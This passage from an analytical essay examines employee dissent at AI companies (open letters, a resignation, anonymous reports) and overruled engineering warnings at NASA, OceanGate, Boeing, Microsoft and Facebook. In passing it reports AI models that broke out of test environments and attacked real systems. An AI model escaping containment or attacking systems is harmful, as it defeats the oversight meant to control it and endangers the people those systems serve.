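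Competing companies have a similar problem. A company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do, but it has to know that they are willing, and that they know it is willing too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped that staff in the United States and China would all see that the others wanted to slow down, and wrote, "that's when coordination becomes possible." The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published in 2023, had the same stated purpose.

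This account only partly fits the messages at Anthropic. Coxon's colleagues already knew that they agreed with each other, so they learned little about their own group from his posts. But they now knew that executives, rival companies and politicians had heard the same thing, and that it would be harder for anyone to claim otherwise.

Acting together can also make objecting worthwhile for the engineer. Objecting alone had an expected cost of 1.0 month's pay and an expected benefit of 0.4. If 100 engineers sign a joint objection, and this cuts each person's chance of dismissal to 0.5% and of a reputation as a complainer to 5%, the expected cost falls to (0.005 × 12) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.11 months' pay. If the joint objection raises the chance of a delay by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit to each engineer is 0.50 × 8 = 4 months' pay.

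However, the average signature contributes only half a percentage point, worth 0.005 × 8 = 0.04 months' pay. That is still less than 0.11 months' pay, so each engineer does best if the others sign and they don't. Organisers can reduce the risk by collecting names in private and publishing them only once enough people have signed, but they can't remove the temptation to let others do the signing. Some people value having spoken, as Hirschman later recognised, and they will sign anyway.

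A collective statement can create common knowledge only of the views it states clearly. The July signatories' comments show that their views differed widely. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. They could all support developing the option to slow down, but readers couldn't tell from the signatures how many wanted to use it.

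Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called the wording "softpedaling". He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that sometimes break out of test environments or to models that might one day wipe out humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that stronger wording would have attracted fewer and less prominent signatories. Both seem right, and organisers of any joint statement have to choose between a clearer message and more signatories.

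### What the statements caused

The clearest effects were on what other people said. Hubinger's post was plainly a response to Coxon, since it opened by saying that Coxon was correct. In an interview, Representative Ro Khanna of California called the outpouring from AI staff a wake-up call to Congress. After the Axios report in November, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation, though they also credit the chief executives who called for a slowdown a few days later.

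It is harder to show that any company changed a decision. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training "partly in response" to staff concerns, but both were also investigating models that had attacked real systems, which would have been enough reason to pause.

The order of events rules out some causes. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A month before the July letter, Anthropic published research that pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress four days after Coxon's posts. The posts may have affected the essay's timing, but Amodei had signed the July letter and so already held much the same view.

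The November report has the same problem. On 30 November, six days after it appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress to let the government halt development of dangerous models. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* names other pressures that had made safety legislation more likely, including Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had announced its own delays on 18 November, before the Axios report.

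Public statements may work partly by making private argument easier. Six people told the New York Times that after Coxon resigned, some employees urged top executives to pause development. At a staff meeting that week, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. An engineer who had been afraid to raise the subject could now do so by mentioning the news. Outsiders would need meeting minutes or honest accounts from executives to detect this effect.

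### What the dissenter gives up, and what outsiders can't check

People who resign lose most of their influence over the decisions that worried them. They can no longer see test results or speak at the meeting before a release, and what they know about the company's models soon goes out of date. Resignations can also leave fewer people to raise later warnings. If three members of a team of ten have doubts and all three leave, the company may replace them with people who have none, and nobody will object to the next release.

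Supporters can answer that resigning makes a warning more believable, because people seldom give up a good salary for a belief they don't hold. Coxon left when Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But resigning is weaker evidence of sincerity when AI researchers can easily find other well-paid work, and a sincere warning can still be wrong.

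The effect may also weaken with repetition. The headline of KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* calls Coxon "another AI employee" who has quit over safety. Nolan thought Coxon's case differed from earlier ones because senior colleagues still at Anthropic confirmed some of what he said. A resignation may work best when others stay and speak up, which is roughly what Mishkin recommended.

Readers still can't check many of the claims. Axios didn't name the employees it quoted, and Inc. Russia notes that nobody outside the companies can assess the unreleased models those employees described. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement. A public statement also has to leave out the confidential details that would settle a technical dispute. Newspaper readers mostly have to decide whom to trust, whereas an internal reviewer with access to the tests could find out whether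 the engineer's doubt was sound.

### Four per cent of the staff

People choose whether to sign a letter, so signatories may differ from their colleagues. On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
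| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect count of employees and more people signed later. Some of the roughly 96% of staff who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, some may have feared signing it, and others may have wanted something stronger. The list therefore gives a minimum number of supporters and almost no information about everyone else's views. It also shows that support reached the top of the companies, and thezvi notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

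The November report has a similar weakness. Even if all two dozen sources had been employees, they would have been about one in 670 of the staff Trask counted at Anthropic and OpenAI. They may have known what many colleagues thought, but a journalist is more likely to hear from people who are worried enough to talk.

A survey that approached a defined group of people would be better evidence. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of advanced AI. AI companies could ask all their employees similar questions in an anonymous survey and publish the results.

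### A protest the company endorses

The July letter barely counts as internal dissent. It did not criticise any company's decision or ask the companies to do anything. Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive. That made signing safer, but it also made the signatures weaker evidence of what employees would say against their leaders' wishes.

The signatories had a good reason to address the government. Companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law, a concern two people described to the New York Times, and no single company can control what its rivals do. Executives and staff may also sincerely want the same thing. Even so, the many anonymous signatures suggest that some employees thought signing was risky, though others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

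Critics have less confidence in the executives. The digital rights group Fight for the Future responded to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown in September with *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). As the title suggests, the group saw no conflict between distrusting the people who raised the alarm and believing in the danger. A company that endorses a request to the government can appear responsible while it keeps training models. Coxon's statement was harder to endorse because he said the company he was leaving was behaving irresponsibly. The fears about profit in the November report were also about the companies' own leaders.

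### When almost everyone signs

OpenAI's employees had already shown how powerful collective action could be. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

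This is probably the clearest case of AI staff forcing a decision, and their threat to leave explains much of their success. The company would have been worth little without the people who built its models. The July signatories made no threat. Three years later, Korbak and colleagues repeated a slogan from the 2023 campaign in their own letter: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

The 2023 letter also put pressure on employees who thought the board might have been right. Refusing to sign takes courage once nine in ten colleagues have signed. Colleagues could see who was missing from the list, and anyone missing might soon have to work for the executive whose return they had declined to support. The threshold that helps a hidden majority speak can therefore also silence a minority. If 300 employees sign out of conviction and 400 more sign because so many others have, the list shows 700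 supporters without distinguishing the two groups.

Some of those who signed may also have been protecting their jobs or the value of their shares, and nobody can know how many had private doubts. But an engineer who agreed with the directors had little chance of a fair hearing that week. Open argument, internal channels and reports to regulators are all ways to disagree with management, but this engineer would have had to disagree with almost every colleague.

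## Engineering disasters in which an internal warning was overruled

An engineer whose objection is overruled seldom finds out who was right, because the product usually goes out and nothing obvious happens. An accident can show publicly whether a warning was correct, and an official inquiry can then collect the memos and question the people who wrote and received them. The fullest record of this kind concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

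### What the engineers knew about the seals

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the accident to a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters from steel segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings. The first ring was supposed to hold back the hot gas, and the second was a backup.

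In 1977 a pressure test showed that the booster joints opened slightly under load instead of closing, which could prevent the backup ring from sealing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster programme, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and the basic design stayed the same. In December 1982 Marshall conceded, in its formal list of critical parts, that failure of the first ring alone could destroy the shuttle.

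By then a shuttle had come back with a burned ring. The damage became more frequent in 1984. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far, and hot gas got past the first ring in two of them. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, found that the grease between the rings had turned "jet black". Thiokol then squeezed some rings and pulled the metal away from them about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real booster the seal had to form within a fraction of a second.

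On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed completely and the gas began to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, issued a "launch constraint", a formal notice that NASA had to deal with the problem before flying again. He then waived it for six flights in a row. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same failure in a joint between segments could result in "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

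In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed the joint. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". NASA staff marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two senior officials in charge of the shuttle programme, had never heard of the constraint or the waivers.

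### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Ebeling called the Thiokol engineers together that afternoon, and the forecast alarmed them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, asked for a conference call with NASA and told his colleagues in Utah that engineers, not programme managers, should decide what temperature was safe for launch.

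In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and proposed telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, heard only "some questions and issues" and decided not to tell him.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people at three sites. The engineers presented the history of ring damage and their test results, and Lund recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. According to Boisjoly, nobody in the room in Utah spoke in favour of launching. But someone on the line pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight launched at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said that he couldn't, but that the cold was a move "away from goodness".

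Mulloy argued that the data didn't undermine the case for relying on the first ring. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Under such a rule, he said, NASA might have to wait until April. He doubted that anyone outside the room in Florida heard the remark about April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first stood by his engineers, then asked for five minutes off the line.

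The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch.

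The managers based their argument on tests in which a ring had still sealed after engineers cut away far more rubber than any flight had burned off. They also expected the second ring to work if the first one didn't. But the tests were of damaged rings, and Boisjoly and Thompson feared that a cold, stiff ring would move too slowly to seal at all. Marshall had also formally stopped counting on the second ring as a backup three years earlier.

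At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly was upset, but he told the Rogers Commission that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Andy Grove and Jeff Bezos would call this disagreeing and committing. Because nobody spoke up, the company appeared united to people at Marshall. Under Grove's rule, a dissenter can stop arguing once a decision is made, but the company doesn't have to hide the disagreement from a customer relying on its advice.

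In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He said that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one explaining it to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Around 11:30 p.m. they telephoned Aldrich to discuss the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said the matter belonged at his level and had been settled there. At 5 a.m. he told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about it. Lucas was not in the chain of people approving the launch and told no one else.

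The shuttle lifted off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. This is believable, although people have good reason to say it after an accident, because even Hardy, who disliked the engineers' recommendation, had refused to overrule it.

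Other rumoured motives have been harder to confirm. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that nobody ever proved that the President's State of the Union address, due later that day, had put pressure on NASA to launch. It adds that some people suspected Thiokol's executives were worried about a new booster contract.

### Proving it safe and proving it unsafe

Before a launch, NASA normally expected its contractors to show that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that on the evening of 27 January he instead ended up looking for a way to prove that the booster would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." He said he had never had such comments from Marshall before. He realized only several days later that the roles had switched, though Boisjoly had felt it at the time.

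The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly why this demand was impossible to meet. Of the six joints between segments on Challenger's boosters, five held. An engineer who had "proved" that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them, even on the flight that killed the crew. Suppose that each of the six seals had an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one would fail is then

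1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The engineer could honestly say that any given seal would probably hold and still be right to oppose the launch.

When evidence is thin, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. Nobody had tested the joint at 31°F, which would normally have been a reason to wait, but it became a reason to launch because the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. The engineer at the AI company could face the same reversal if the manager asks for proof that the old cyberattack tests are misleading. Only new tests could supply that proof, and the manager has refused them.

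The Challenger engineers could have made a stronger argument from data that NASA and Thiokol already had. On the eve of the launch, the managers compared launch temperatures only for earlier flights with O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, it found that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
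|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Seven of the 24 flights had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven was about 0.3%, because only 35 of the 10,626 ways to pick four flights out of 24 include only flights with damage. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the cutoff between 63°F and 66°F was chosen after the results were known.

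Cold still seems to be a cause of the damage, even allowing for a change in how Thiokol tested these joints. From February 1984 Thiokol checked them for leaks at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. Of the 15 flights after that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 1% of the time. Nobody could tell from these figures, however, how likely a complete failure was at 31°F.

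Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done this analysis. Boisjoly and his colleagues were right about the danger and its cause, but they argued mainly from one bad flight, some laboratory tests and their professional judgement. Their 53°F limit was also odd, because the flight at that temperature had some of the worst damage. McDonald could see why NASA had challenged the limit, but not why anyone would accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the booster was supposed to be qualified for.

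### Did anyone knowingly gamble?

Feynman compared the years of flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, because each safe return made the next flight look less risky. Many people read the Commission's account as a story of managers who broke rules and took a chance to stay on schedule.

When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch, she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct and believed she had found one. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose three of the most controversial apparent rule violations to study in depth, and found that NASA's staff had followed NASA's rules in each case. She abandoned her hypothesis, worked from an archive of more than 122,000 pages of documents, and concluded in a 1996 book that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct".

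Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the launch constraint required him to show, before each flight, that the latest damage was still within what earlier tests and analysis allowed. By his account, he was following the constraint each of the six times he waived it, though to an outsider the waivers sound like repeatedly ignoring a safety rule.

Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture cause departures from norms, in this case safety protocols, to become ingrained. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

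Engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage gradually. The designers had expected no burning. When 0.053 inches of one ring burned away on the second flight, engineers looked for the cause and later calculated that the worst possible loss was 0.090 inches. A laboratory ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which gave them a margin of about 5% and a reason to keep flying. In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, far more than the supposed maximum. Thiokol and Marshall blamed a weak leak test, made the test stricter, and kept flying. Each step had a technical justification, and none required anyone to decide that the crew's lives were worth risking.

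The dissenters had been part of this. Boisjoly told the Commission that the laboratory results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. McDonald had signed the December letter that asked NASA to close the O-ring problem. This supports Vaughan's account, because people brave enough to oppose the launch are unlikely to have spent the previous year knowingly gambling.

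Vaughan's theory explains the years before the Challenger launch better than it explains the evening before it. That evening, the engineers said plainly that the flight was outside their experience, and Thiokol's managers changed their minds only after NASA, an important customer, objected. Columbia Magazine's summary of her view says the engineers lacked enough data to persuade NASA, but under the usual burden of proof their data would probably have been enough to postpone the launch.

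Vaughan's account suggests that misconduct reports could miss such mistakes. An investigator who compared Marshall's decisions with the rules in late 1985 might have found that everyone had complied. A procedure limited to breaches of a safety framework might therefore have rejected a complaint about the O-rings, but OpenAI's channel would have accepted it because it takes safety concerns that involve no broken rule.

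### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. A piece of insulating foam about two feet long came off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour (NASA, 2011). Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

NASA came to accept foam loss in the same way as O-ring damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, engineers early in the programme were extremely worried about falling debris, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Managers grew used to the foam loss as shuttles returned despite it.

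NASA had about two weeks to act during Columbia's last flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* records that, the day after launch, engineers noticed on film that foam had struck the shuttle. The people assessing the damage asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which military or intelligence equipment could have taken, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. Furniss, a journalist who covered the investigation, reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting an offer of images from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency.

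A senior official later said in remarks published by SpaceRef that NASA could have had the images by declaring the matter urgent, but that "we had no basis upon which to determine urgency." The images were the obvious way to determine it, so the engineers again had to show that there was a danger before anyone would let them look for it.

The Columbia engineers were asking for information, whereas Boisjoly had predicted a disaster. Their request was easier to grant than a warning like his, but also easier to put off. Furniss noted that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome, since the crew might have had no way to repair the wing. The engineers were right that the strike needed a closer look, but that does not mean listening to them would have saved the crew.

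The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, blamed the loss of both Challenger and Columbia partly on NASA's organisation. It found attitudes that were "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic", although it had expected a vigorous safety organisation after the Challenger reforms. At a lunch after the board reported, a woman told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine. NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for dissenting opinions.

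### The Titan and the 737 MAX

The warning at OceanGate reached the chief executive, Stockton Rush, directly, whereas the warnings at NASA got lost among people who mostly meant to listen. OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, told Rush that the company's submersible, the Titan, was unsafe, and set out his concerns in a 2018 report. Rush fired him. In June 2023 the Titan imploded on a dive, killing all five people on board, including Rush.

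At a hearing after the accident, Lochridge, who had been particularly worried about the hull, said it had been "inevitable something was going to happen" (Michigan Public, 2025). The official inquiry made 17 safety recommendations (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025). It identified Rush as a major reason for the disaster and found that he had ignored repeated warnings (Deliso, 2025). Investigators documented several cases in which OceanGate dismissed or threatened staff who questioned safety, according to The Jerusalem Post. The company also filed a lawsuit intended to silence a whistleblower, according to DredgeWire (2025).

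In 2018 Lochridge also complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. According to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*, the Coast Guard found that OSHA didn't follow up on the complaint properly. Better communication between OSHA and the Coast Guard might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic dives. LawAI had a similar worry about reports to officials in California.

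Rush's death also suggests that making leaders share the danger will lead them to heed warnings only if they believe the danger exists. He travelled in the submersible himself, but a leader who is convinced that a design is safe does not feel at risk.

The link between warning and disaster is less clear in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the aircraft, told a congressional committee in December 2019 that he had written to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018. He warned that tired workers and a rushed schedule were putting quality at risk, and urged Boeing to pause production. Boeing continued production, and Pierson retired in August 2018. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

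Investigators, however, mainly blamed flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a sensor. Pierson has argued that factory problems may have contributed to those readings. His warning about the production line could still have been right, but it didn't concern the software's design, so the crashes don't vindicate him the way the O-ring failure vindicated Boisjoly.

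### What the cases have in common

| Case | Form of the warning | Time available | What the recipient stood to lose by acting | What happened to those who warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Memos from July 1985; a recommendation not to launch | Six months, then one night | NASA, its launch schedule; Thiokol, the goodwill of its main customer | Overruled; Boisjoly and McDonald later said Thiokol cut their responsibilities after they testified |
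| Columbia, 2003 | Requests for images of the wing | About two weeks | Managers would have had to treat a familiar problem as an emergency | No known punishment |
| Titan, 2023 | A written safety report and a complaint to OSHA | About five years | Rush, his design and his business | Dismissed |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | An email asking for a pause in production | Over four months before the first crash | Boeing, its delivery schedule | Retired |

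More time did not reliably help, because a company with plenty of time can keep postponing the fix. The Challenger engineers had one evening to make their final warning, but Thiokol and NASA had already had six months to act on Boisjoly's memo. Lochridge's warning went unheeded for five years.

Managers can also overrule a warning without punishing the person who raised it. Before the launch, nobody threatened Boisjoly with dismissal, and he spoke as forcefully as he could. In the terms used earlier, he was willing to bear C, the personal cost of speaking, but p, the chance of changing the decision, was too low. A ban on retaliation would therefore not have saved the Challenger crew, though it might have protected Lochridge's job.

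The cases also differ in how far the warning got. Thiokol's engineers convinced their own vice president, but their objections then went no further than two managers at Marshall. Boisjoly or McDonald might have prevented the launch if they had been able to go directly to Aldrich. At OceanGate, Lochridge had already taken his warning to Rush, who ran the company, so he needed someone outside it with the power to stop the dives.

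### Warnings that no inquiry examines

These cases come from inquiries, which governments set up after disasters, so they don't show that overruled engineers are usually right. If Challenger had landed safely, nobody would have questioned 34 people about a conference call, and the engineers' objection might have been remembered only as an example of Thiokol's past caution.

Someone who studies only disasters can't see how disaster depends on warnings, because they have left out the cases in which no disaster occurred. Managers at NASA and Thiokol made a similar mistake with the O-rings. They looked only at flights with damage, so they could not see how damage depended on temperature.

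Suppose that ten of 1,000 launches end in disaster, and that an engineer objected before nine of those ten. Inquiries into the disasters would report that 90% followed a warning, no matter how many safe launches had also drawn objections. If engineers had objected to 20 of the 990 safe launches, 9 of the 29 warnings, or 31%, would have come before a disaster. If they had objected to 200 of the safe launches, the figure would be 9 of 209, or about 4%. In both cases a launch with an objection is far more dangerous than one without, but a manager might reasonably respond differently to a 4% risk of disaster than to a 31% risk.

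Overruled warnings that don't come true rarely become public. One from the morning of the Challenger launch did, but only because something else destroyed the shuttle. Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch tower could break loose and damage the heat shield, and told NASA's managers that it could not assure them that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers calculated that the ice would miss, and Aldrich went ahead. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and concluded that the ice had not caused the accident, but still thought the decision to launch with so much ice was questionable. It also found that NASA again appeared to expect a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, rather than safe.

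Even then, it isn't clear that Rockwell was wrong. Its chief engineer on the problem thought serious damage unlikely but couldn't rule it out. A warning of a 5% chance of damage should be followed by no damage 95% of the time, so one safe outcome is only weak evidence against it. Safe flights were also weak evidence against Boisjoly's warning. Five shuttle missions flew and returned between his memo of July 1985 and the Challenger disaster, and a sceptic who assessed him on that record in mid-January 1986 would have thought his judgement poor.

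A correct warning that people heed can look just like a false alarm, because the disaster never happens. If Aldrich had heard the engineers' warning and waited for a warmer day, Challenger might well have flown safely. Nobody would have known that the delay saved seven lives, and Mulloy could have complained for years that Thiokol had held up a launch for nothing.

Hindsight also makes the surviving warnings look better. Large organisations regularly produce worried memos, and after an accident investigators search for the ones that seem to have predicted it, so even a vague warning can look prophetic. Boisjoly's warning was more specific than most. Before the launch, he and his colleagues named the part, the mechanism and the conditions under which it would fail. Pierson's warning came before two crashes but mainly concerned a different problem from the one that caused them.

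Although these inquiries are good evidence of how a sound warning can get lost, we can learn little from them about how often dissenters are right. To estimate that, an organisation would have to record objections when people make them, including how likely the objector thinks the problem is, and then follow up all the decisions, including those that turned out well.

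## Overruled and punished warnings at software and AI companies

Software and AI companies seldom face the kind of inquiry that follows a shuttle accident. Most of what outsiders know about their internal disputes comes from former employees, leaked documents and lawsuits, and the two sides often disagree about both what happened and who was right.

A company suppresses a warning if it keeps the warning from people who could act on it or penalises the person who gave it. If people with authority weigh the warning and decide against it, they have overruled it, which is not in itself suppression, even if the decision turns out badly. The same warning can be both overruled and suppressed. Thiokol overruled its engineers' objection to the Challenger launch, and managers at Marshall then kept the objection from the officials above them.

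### Microsoft's sign-in flaw

Andrew Harris, a security specialist who had worked for the US Defense Department, joined Microsoft in 2014. While investigating a break-in at another technology company in 2016, he found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that lets people sign in once to use nearly all their work software. The investigative newsroom ProPublica published his account in June 2024.

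To use the flaw, an attacker breaks into a server on the customer's premises, perhaps by tricking an employee with a fake email. The attacker then steals the private key that the product uses to sign "tokens", which online services accept as proof that a user has logged in. With the key, the attacker can forge a token for any user, including one with the highest level of access. The services treat the forged token as genuine, so the attacker leaves little trace. Harris later learned that a forged token also gets past extra login checks, such as a code sent by text message.

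Harris took the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, whose staff decide which reported flaws the company must fix. They declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, which they said was the "security boundary". Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time. The centre later published a definition, and Harris's flaw still fell outside it.

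Harris then approached the product's managers. Because a permanent fix would take time, he proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single sign-on feature in the meantime. By Harris's account, Mark Morowczynski, a product manager, agreed that the flaw was serious but objected that a public warning would alert hackers. Morowczynski also objected that turning off the feature would inconvenience federal employees, who had to log in with smart cards, and that this could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract. Harris recalled Morowczynski telling him that this was "a business decision, not a technical one".

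The security firm CyberArk published a description of the flaw in 2017. Harris went back to the response centre, the product managers and two senior supervisors, without success. He left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the company SolarWinds and had entered the networks of several US agencies. They used the flaw to steal data and emails from some of those networks. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature.

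Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. CyberArk's experience partly supports the claim about consensus. When its staff mentioned the flaw to about ten researchers from various companies, the researchers asked what the big deal was. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in 2021 that hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then (nine cases). If Microsoft had followed Harris's advice, the hackers would still have entered through the SolarWinds updates, though they might have found it harder to reach customers' data in the cloud.

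Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike, but three former colleagues remembered his complaints from before the attack. A senior technology official at the New York Police Department also confirmed that Harris had warned him about the flaw.

In ProPublica's account, Harris was overruled, but nobody threatened him or forbade him to speak. The process was still poor. The response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and a former member said staff looked for reasons to close them. Product managers earned promotions by releasing features rather than by fixing flaws. Harris complained that Microsoft had no inspector general he could appeal to. He had used a formal channel, but its rules excluded his concern, and the people who could have made an exception were responsible for selling the product.

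### Facebook's research and Meta's contract

Outsiders could eventually examine the flaw Harris warned about, but the evidence that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 came from Facebook's own researchers. Haugen, a former product manager there, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the SEC. According to AIWI's summary of her case, the documents showed that Facebook knew its products caused harm and concealed it.

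The best-known finding was that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 issues studied, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would create such a large research programme.

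Both accounts of the research can be true, since a product can help more struggling girls than it harms and still harm many. Facebook's researchers could report unwelcome findings to colleagues. If executives read the findings and chose to change little, as Haugen alleged, they overruled the researchers. But parents and legislators could not judge the findings for themselves, because Facebook had not shown them the research.

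Haugen also said Facebook dissolved her team, which worked on political misinformation, after the 2020 election. Facebook said it had moved the team's work into a larger group. Reorganisations are hard to judge from outside, because a company can merge a team for sound reasons and still leave nobody whose main job is to raise a particular concern.

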